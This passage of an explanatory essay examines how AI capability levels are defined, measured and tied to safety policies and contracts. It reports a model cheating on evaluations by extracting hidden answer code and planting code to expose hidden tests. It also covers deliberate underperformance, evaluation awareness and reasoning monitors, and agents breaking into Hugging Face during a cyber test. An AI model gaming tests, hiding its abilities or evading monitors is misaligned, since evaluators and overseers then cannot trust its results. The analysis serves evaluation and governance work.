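Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, is a more direct way to stay under the EU threshold because the Commission does not count the larger model's training compute towards the smaller model's total. Suppose a company trains a parent model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses 2 × 10²³ to generate private training text with it, and trains a smaller model on that text with another 2 × 10²⁴. The smaller model's total is only 2.2 × 10²⁴, less than a quarter of the threshold, though much of its ability may come from the parent. New York's legislature anticipated this in its June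 2025 bill, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

### Changing or replacing the threshold

One response is to keep counting training compute but change the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that regulators and expert groups regularly review the EU threshold. It isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. More models now exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a reason to raise it, but achieving a given result takes less compute than before, which is a reason to lower it. Raising it to 10²⁶ would put Ox below the threshold and Wren even further below it.

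Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute" a promising alternative. This measure adjusts training compute for improvements in methods. If methods have become three times as efficient since some base year, Wren's 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would count as 2.7 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. But regulators would have to agree on the rate of improvement, and estimates differ widely.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests counting inference compute as well as training compute, by taking a weighted sum of their logarithms. Suppose Wren uses 10¹⁷ FLOP per answer and Ox uses 10¹⁴. Ox's training compute is higher by 0.35 powers of ten, and Wren's inference compute is higher by 3. Wren therefore has the higher sum if the weight on inference is more than about 12 per cent of the weight on training.

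This would rank the two models correctly, but only as long as people use them that way. If Ox's users also let it spend 10¹⁷ FLOP per answer, it scores higher than Wren however training and inference are weighted. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* objects that any threshold that includes inference would depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. A developer can't know before training how people will use a model, so the measure would lose one of the main advantages of training compute.

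Regulators could instead supervise how companies run their models. Ansari rates 20 methods for monitoring or controlling inference and finds that 15 of them already have a technical basis in commercial products. None is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. The ratings don't cover people who run models on their own computers, and they are largely one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. Monitoring individual requests would also raise privacy problems, because it reveals far more about users than monitoring a training run does.

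Another report in the EU's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring capability directly, by combining a model's results on a varied set of benchmarks into one or a few scores and using these to identify high-impact capabilities. Such a score would probably identify Wren as high-impact but not Ox, though Krakauer's results give some reason to doubt that a single score can describe newer models well. Nobody can test a model until it has been trained, so the Commission would still need compute, or a forecast based on it, for early notice.

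## Testing whether a system has reached a level

Once a developer has trained a model, an evaluator can test it directly against the criterion instead of relying on compute. Even for a boundary as specific as "completes tasks that take a skilled person an hour", the evaluator has to decide how often the system must succeed, what counts as success, what software to run the model in and how many tasks to use. Any of these choices can change whether a system reaches the level, even if the model stays the same.

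### How often the system has to succeed

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with a success rate of 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the organisation updates with new results, describes the procedure:

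1. Pay skilled people to do each task, and take the geometric mean of the successful times.
2. Run the agent six times on every task.
3. Fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent, or 80 per cent for a stricter horizon.

The curve is logistic in the logarithm of the human time, which means it has this form:

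*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do a task, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of METR's researchers, uses the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR's figure on its original tasks was 4 hours 49 minutes, and the same model's 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two points fix *b* at about 0.58, and the rest of the curve follows:

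| Time a skilled person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |

A level that requires one-hour tasks is ambiguous unless it gives a success rate, because Claude Opus 4.5 reaches it at 50 per cent but not at 80 per cent. Extending METR's curve to 99 per cent would give a horizon of about seven seconds, but that estimate isn't credible. METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

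A system with a 50 per cent success rate may succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would be much more useful to a buyer whose work resembles the first third than to one whose work resembles the second.

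The result also depends on how many attempts a system gets and how many must be correct. A system that gets a question right 90 per cent of the time will almost certainly get it right at least once in five tries, but it will get all five right only 59 per cent of the time. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* announced a test of 544 elementary questions that a model should answer correctly every time, even when someone varies them slightly.

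Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Suppose levels were defined by time horizons, with boundaries at 3 minutes, 30 minutes and 5 hours. The step from 3 to 30 minutes would be much easier than the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both multiply the task length by ten.

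### Whether cheating counts

The evaluator also needs a rule for runs in which the system gets the right result in a forbidden way. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same kind of harness (the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and retry rules). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it planted code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

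The 50 per cent horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest of three figures puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

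In a hypothetical test, a system attempts 20 long tasks, solves 8 properly, fails 6 and cheats on 6. Its success rate is 40 per cent (8/20) if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent (8/14) if the evaluator discards the runs with cheating, and 70 per cent (14/20) if cheating counts as success. If the level requires 50 per cent, the system reaches it under the second and third rules but not the first.

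No rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats suits every purpose. Someone using the system to write software wants cheating to count as failure, since a program that only fools the tests is useless. But that rule may underestimate the most the system could do, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Discarding the runs removes the tasks on which the model cheats most, and in GPT-5.6 Sol's case it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The best remedy is probably to close the loophole and run the task again, if there is time.

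METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The judgement is reasonable, but the trend is weak evidence about any one model, because such a test is supposed to detect a model that breaks the trend.

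### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how few actions the player needs, and 100 per cent means completing every level at least as efficiently as a human baseline. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, set that baseline by having about 500 members of the public play.

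ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results from September 2026 for the same model. In the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, so it loses its hidden reasoning between requests. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to preserve that reasoning and to condense the conversation when it gets long (compaction).

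| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in OpenAI's adapter than with maximum effort in the standard harness. The adapter run also cost less, about $23,000 against $26,000. If a level required 60 per cent, Astra would reach it at every setting in the adapter but only at the maximum setting in the standard harness.

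In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a gain similar to Astra's for GPT-5.6 Sol from retained reasoning and compaction. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens in the game, and uses it to plan. This harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 95.4 per cent. ARC Prize hasn't verified that result, and the games are public. The researchers also reran low-scoring games at a higher setting and kept the better score, though rerunning a few games can hardly explain a gain of 82 points.

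Comparing two models' scores is misleading if the models were tested on different harnesses. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the first score came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra still leads by a very wide margin, 62.7 per cent to 7.8 per cent.

OpenAI used Astra's launch to argue that AGI was arriving. Its president, Greg Brockman, said people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI was created, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, said in OpenAI's announcement that Astra had effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark". But his foundation declined to call Astra AGI. When the foundation launched the test, it said that a perfect score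 would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

Critics quoted the lower score and objected that other developers can't use OpenAI's adapter. That is a good reason not to rank companies by the adapter result, but a weaker objection to the result itself. Astra's users normally get its memory features too, and anyone who judges systems by what they can do has little reason to remove them. ARC Prize publishes both scores with labels, but believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. So part of the dispute is about whether the word "AGI" applies to a model or to a model with its software. Even if everyone agreed on that, a score of 99.9 per cent on these games would show little about how well a system handles work with unclear goals. Live Science reports that Astra did no better than its predecessor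 on a broader index of tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis.

A smaller argument concerned which score OpenAI reported. A draft sent to journalists gave 98.6 per cent, and the published page gave 99.9. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed shifting figures like these to "benchmaxxing", the habit of rerunning a test with slightly different settings to find the highest score. Both numbers appear in ARC Prize's results, one at maximum effort and one at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched from one to the other. The difference here is only 1.3 points, but the same choice in the standard harness would change the score by eight.

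### Too few tasks

Suppose a level requires 80 per cent success and a system passes 41 tasks out of 50, or 82 per cent. It appears to have reached the level. But the 50 tasks are a sample of all the tasks the evaluator might have used, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives a range of plausible values for the true rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

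With *p* = 0.82, *n* = 50 and *z* = 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval, this comes to 0.797 ± 0.105, or about 69 to 90 per cent. The 80 per cent bar is well inside that range, so the test doesn't show whether the system meets it.

Any result from 35 to 45 passes out of 50 would be just as inconclusive. The system would have to pass at least 46 to be clearly above the bar. If its score stayed at 82 per cent, the evaluator would need roughly 1,500 tasks for a conclusive result. Running the same 50 tasks more often doesn't help much, because a system may pass some tasks every time and fail others every time, as GPT-5 did.

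Testing several versions of a system also makes it more likely that one will pass a small test by luck. A system with a true success rate of 75 per cent has about a one in four chance of passing at least 40 out of 50 tasks. If a developer tests five equally good versions, with independent results, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will do so. A reader who hears only about the best version can't know how many were tested, so the developer should report the number.

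Real intervals are often wide. METR estimated the 50 per cent horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. A boundary at two hours or at four would fall inside that interval. The post *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two more successes could noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. It added that many of these tasks were cybersecurity puzzles and machine learning problems, which developers were already training their models to do.

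Anthropic's own threshold shows the same difficulty. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that AI reaches it by speeding up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. METR later estimated a doubled pace, which is exactly at the threshold, but its range of 1.3 to 3 includes values well below and above it. thezvi quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

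Whether the line has been reached also depends on whether it refers to all of the acceleration or only to AI's share, which Anthropic would have to specify. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If that means 80 per cent of the added pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old one, just short of the line. Even if Anthropic clarified the criterion, the range would be too wide to be sure.

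### Faulty and exhausted tests

Adding tasks doesn't make a test more reliable if the tasks are flawed. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real programming problems, checks a model's code with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The Decoder reports that at least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set, so a programmer who made no mistakes might score as little as 84 per cent. If a level required 90 per cent, a system might be unable to reach it without cheating.

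OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. This error raises scores rather than lowering them, because a model that has memorized the accepted solution can pass even a faulty test. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better recall, not better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

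A sound test can also become too easy. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind its original horizons took people eight hours or less. When a model completes nearly all of them, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50 per cent is longer than any task in the test, and small changes in the data can greatly change the estimate. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. One of the intervals for GPT-5.6 Sol extends to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

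When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 models, and each time horizon shifted somewhat, though generally within the earlier margin of error. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, as well as more open-ended ones. Hardly anyone can afford to time a group of experts on projects that last for weeks, so longer tests are likely to depend more on estimates of how long people would take.

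Open-ended tasks also need human judges. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations. METR's staff, who scored the evaluations, found none useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Both tasks are closer to a researcher's work than fixing a bug is, but careful judges are more likely to disagree about whether an evaluation is useful than about whether a program runs.

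The gap between tests and ordinary work may be large. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's success on their own internal tasks. He puts the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, having adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. METR-style horizons would be 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, though these are projections from a general index of capability, not measurements. METR also times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would still leave a gap of three or four times. If he is right, a level based on METR's tasks would describe how a system performs on tidy, self-contained problems, and employers should expect less from the system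 in ordinary work.

### Systems that can do more than the test shows

A system may score low because the evaluator failed to bring out its full ability, a problem researchers call under-elicitation. The prompts may be confusing, a tool may not work, or the model may run out of tokens before finishing. Safety training can also make a model refuse a task it could do. METR tries each new model on a small separate set of tasks, chooses a suitable harness, fixes spurious failures and then runs the main test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it also had access to a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual restrictions.

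This effort gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but it makes models harder to compare because each may get a different harness. ARC Prize's standard harness allows a better comparison but gives a worse estimate of what each model can do. An evaluator placing one system in a capability level should usually prefer the first approach, while a buyer choosing between two systems may prefer the standard harness.

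Evaluation awareness is harder to deal with. A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would in ordinary use. It might take more care, or deliberately do badly to appear less capable. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, which makes the results harder to interpret but doesn't show that the model hid anything.

Evaluators look for deliberate underperformance by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions about the model gave METR further confidence. Reviewing the reasoning works only if the reasoning is honest. METR worries that if later models misbehave less visibly, they may only have learned to avoid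 detection.

For these reasons a pass is more informative than a failure. A system that passes sound tasks without cheating can do them, but a failure shows only that the system didn't do them with the prompts, tools and amount of effort used in that test.

### What a claim has to state

"Our agent has reached Level 3" gives an outsider nothing to check. Like the pass mark in an assisted evaluation or the comparison group behind a percentile, most of the missing details are things the evaluator had to choose anyway. For an invented office agent, the full claim might contain the following:

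| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Scheme and boundary | Second edition of the scheme, in which Level 3 requires 80% success on office tasks that take a trained clerk two hours |
| System | Exact model version and reasoning setting, the harness and its tools, and a spending limit of $5 a task |
| Tasks | 400 unpublished tasks, each timed with three clerks and checked for faults |
| Scoring | First attempt only, with cheating and refusals counted as failures and listed separately |
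| Result | 344 of 400, or 86%, with a 95% interval of 82 to 89% |
| Evaluator | An outside firm in October 2026, which tested one version and published everything except the tasks |

Another evaluator could repeat this test with new tasks of the same kind to see whether the result holds. If the developer later changes the model or the harness, it will be clear that the claim covers only the old combination.

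The scheme should also state, before the test, how to treat a result whose uncertainty interval includes the threshold. A buyer who needs a reliable agent would sensibly treat 41 out of 50 as not good enough. For a dangerous capability, such as the cyber skills that led OpenAI to place Astra at its Critical level, it is safer to treat the same result as reaching the threshold.

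## Tying safety measures and contracts to a level

Some schemes require somebody to act when a system reaches a certain level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each promised stronger safeguards for models with certain dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI once had a contract with Microsoft in which valuable rights depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. The company that builds the system usually decides whether it has reached the level, and often stands to gain or lose from that decision.

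### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

In September 2023, Anthropic introduced AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which sorted models by how dangerous they were and set precautions for each level. It modeled them on the four biosafety levels used in biology laboratories, where work with a harmless strain of bacteria requires little more than a lab coat and a sink, while work with the Ebola virus requires a sealed suit with its own air supply.

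Since October 2024, Anthropic has used "ASL" to mean only a set of safeguards, with separate "capability thresholds" marking the points at which a model needs stronger ones. In March 2025 the company also dropped a promise to define the tests for each new level before it built models at the level below. It did so because thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). A model may be close to one threshold in biology and far from another in AI research, so a single number for the whole model would be misleading.

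Anthropic first used ASL-3 in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. The previous standard, ASL-2, included training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and guarding the model's parameters against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 calls for defences against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed ASL-3. The policy required ASL-3 if a model reached a threshold or if Anthropic couldn't yet show that the model was far enough below it. The second condition applied to Opus 4.

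Earlier that month Anthropic had narrowed the standard so that ASL-3 security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal a model. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model. That may well be right, but a standard constrains a company less if the company can change it just before having to meet it. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post from the time of the Opus 4 release, pointed out that such plans were voluntary and that the United States had no binding rules for the most advanced models.

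### What version 3 kept and changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the commitment to pause as part of that earlier policy. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, kept capability thresholds and the existing ASL-3 protections but withdrew the unconditional promise.

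For each threshold, Anthropic now lists the measures it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to alone. The two lists can differ a lot. For example, if a model can replace the experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model. For the industry, it recommends that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to steal the model or get around its safeguards.

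Anthropic argues that one company's pause could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and it can choose to pause in other cases. The argument has some force in a close race. But under the old policy, outsiders who knew that a model had crossed a threshold could tell what Anthropic had to do next, whereas now they would also need to know how Anthropic rates its competitors.

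### The words that decide

The table lists five boundaries, with the deciding words in italics. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's names for its two thresholds on chemical and biological weapons. The Google DeepMind entry comes from the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, which calls such boundaries "critical capability levels". A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

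| Level | What the model can do | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | *Significantly* help people with *basic technical backgrounds* to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with catastrophic results | A trial of novices with and without the model, on harmless substitute tasks |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | *Functionally substitute* for *scarce* experts in developing *novel* weapons, *end-to-end* | Tests of each stage, judged by such experts |
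| OpenAI, High (cyber) | Build zero-day exploits that work remotely against *well-defended* systems, or *meaningfully assist* complex, stealthy intrusions | Working exploits, or a trial of attackers with and without the model |
| OpenAI, Critical (cyber) | Build zero-day exploits *of all severity levels* for *many hardened* critical systems *without human intervention*, or plan and carry out *novel* attacks *end-to-end* from a high-level goal | Unaided attacks on a broad sample of hardened systems |
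| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift | Help with *high-impact* cyberattacks enough to add *expected harm* at *severe* scale | Capability tests, plus a forecast of who would attack and what damage they would do |

"Significantly" is hard to apply because it doesn't specify a size. Suppose 500 novices attempt a task with the model and 60 succeed, while another 500 attempt it without the model and 20 succeed. The model has tripled the success rate, from 4 to 12 per cent, but 88 per cent of its users still fail. A statistician would call the difference significant, meaning only that chance is unlikely to explain it. Anthropic would still have to decide whether eight percentage points are enough for CB-1, and it could do so before seeing the results.

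Footnotes make CB-2 more precise. The weapons must be able to do harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from leading universities, and the experts it lacks might number in the hundreds worldwide. The team without the model has access only to the best AI of 2023. This fixed baseline matters because comparing each new model with the previous year's could make every one look like a small step.

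The term "end-to-end" makes the threshold considerably harder to meet. Anthropic lists four stages: designing the agent, checking that it works, formulating it and spreading it. If a model could replace the expert at each stage 80 per cent of the time, and failures were independent, it would get through all four only 41 per cent of the time. Nobody can responsibly test the whole sequence, so evaluators have to judge the stages separately and estimate how well they fit together.

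Cybersecurity is easier to test, since an evaluator can run an exploit on their own computer and see whether it works. The words that are hard to apply there are "many", which has no number attached, and "hardened", which describes any system whose owner has strengthened it against attack. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes High capability as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as opening unprecedented new ones. In cybersecurity the boundary also depends on how independently a model can work. A model that only helps a skilled attacker can be High, but both routes to Critical require it to be able to work largely by itself, whether or not its developer lets it.

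Google DeepMind's wording refers to expected harm, which depends partly on how many people would attack and how well their targets defend themselves. The same model could therefore cross the boundary because hospitals stopped updating their software. The February 2025 edition had set a cyber level at reducing the resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more, which testers could at least try to measure in hours and money.

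### GPT-6 Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI moved from doubt to a finding in 25 days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, was at the Critical level. Without waiting for a firmer answer, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that failed to meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitoring of its reasoning for risky actions.

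On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary. By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because agents running its other models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber test in July. OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August.

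In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September and described some of the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a version from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on these, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that took control of a computer when a hardened browser opened a web page. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

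These results show that Astra's exploits work against hardened targets. They are weaker evidence that the exploits work against "many" systems, since the two expert-led examples involve one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's summary also describes Astra as working "without a person guiding each step", a slightly weaker condition than "without human intervention". A strict reader could ask for examples from more systems and a record of what the experts did during the tests. But a company that waited for a long list of compromised critical systems would apply its safeguards very late.

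Astra's designated level describes what it can do with its safeguards off. OpenAI still planned to make the model widely available because it concluded that the safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough. It planned to limit advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned users that false alarms could interrupt even work unrelated to cybersecurity.

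In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Refusals alone would be poor protection against a persistent attacker, so OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitors accounts over time.

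OpenAI worked out much of this under pressure. In April 2025, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company hadn't yet decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. Sixteen months later, OpenAI was holding back parts of Astra's development while it strengthened and tested the safeguards.

### Why Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

Anthropic faced a similar doubt in June 2026 but decided the other way. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, a report published with the model, Anthropic judged that the model had CB-1 capabilities but did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

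These statements are consistent. Suppose a team with money and trained scientists works twice as fast with the model but still needs one of the world's few hundred specialists for a crucial stage. The model has helped the team significantly but has not replaced the specialist.

However, the wording of CB-2 had changed two weeks earlier. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the earlier version focused on assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and that Anthropic described the revision as a clarification. Significant help for a well-resourced team sounds much closer to the old wording than to the new. Anthropic says the new text better matches the threat that concerns it, and the text is more specific. Even so, a reader comparing Mythos 5 with an earlier model needs to know which version of CB-2 each assessment used.

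Anthropic had also changed how it treated uncertainty. Under the rule it applied to Opus 4, a model needed stronger safeguards unless Anthropic could show that it was far enough below the threshold. A "much less clear judgment" would probably have failed that test. In September, Anthropic again placed its newer Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 "with some uncertainty" and used the same biological safeguards for Fable 5.1 as for Fable 5.

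### Levels assigned as a precaution

Developers assign levels early because the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is above a threshold, *C* the cost of safeguards it turns out not to need, and *L* the harm from leaving out safeguards it does need. Treating the model as above the threshold is the cheaper choice when:

*p* > *C* / *L*

If the harm would be 50 times the cost of a safeguard, the developer should add the safeguard whenever the probability of harm is above 2 per cent. Adding a safeguard can also be quicker than ruling out a capability. In *Strengthening cyber resilience*, OpenAI says it is planning as though each new model could reach the High capability level.

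This is sensible for safety, but it changes what the label means. OpenAI may treat a model as High because it has been shown to have the capability, or because OpenAI could not rule that out. Dates become misleading as well. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and labeled Astra Critical in September. AI could have gone from High to Critical in less than those seven months, because a precaution can come well before the capability does.

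Precaution also makes it hard to move a model back down a level. If developers give every new model the higher label, the label no longer distinguishes between them. A scheme can avoid this by publishing a status next to the level, such as "demonstrated", "not ruled out" or "ruled out". Astra would then have been "Critical, not ruled out" in August and "Critical, demonstrated" in September, and the developer could have kept the same safeguards throughout.

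In November 2026, Anthropic declared that its AI research threshold, a doubled pace of progress, had been met because of models it had not yet built. The policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" the doubling, provided automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of it. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9, so a year at double the pace would bring a factor of 81.

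Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a company filing of 10 November in which Anthropic based its decision on expected models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though with some uncertainty. Zinner points out that both can be true, since the report was about one model and the filing was about where the research is heading.

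They may have different consequences, though. The policy requires outside review of a risk report that is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses this threshold. It is unclear whether this duty applies if Anthropic as a company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has. A scheme that allows a level to be reached based on expectations should specify which duties start at once and which start only when a model reaches the level.

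### AGI as a term in a contract

Precaution works for safety measures because a company can add them before it is sure that a system has reached a given level. It works badly in a contract between two companies, because calling a system AGI too early takes money or rights from one of them. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and its licence to OpenAI's technology excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, using the definition in its charter. OpenAI could therefore end some of Microsoft's rights by applying the charter's vague phrase "most economically valuable work" to its own product.

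The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI. OpenAI would reach it once its systems could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can measure profits, but profits depend on prices, competitors and customers as well as on what a system can do. A company earning $10 billion a year could reach the total in ten years without improving its product, while one that gave away a highly capable system might never reach it. The definition reportedly depended on the ability to earn the money, so someone would still have had to forecast the profits.

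In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI could therefore no longer decide the matter alone, though the announcement did not include a test for the panel to apply. The companies also reduced the contractual consequences of a declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032 and include models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would continue sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.

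A further agreement in April 2026 removed that last condition. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap. Five months later, OpenAI's president linked Astra to the creation of AGI, but such a remark no longer affected how long the payments would last. The two companies had largely replaced a capability level with dates, which are much easier to verify. Other parties could do the same, or tie payment to a named test with a fixed pass mark, unless they need to know whether a system is AGI.

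### Who should assign the level

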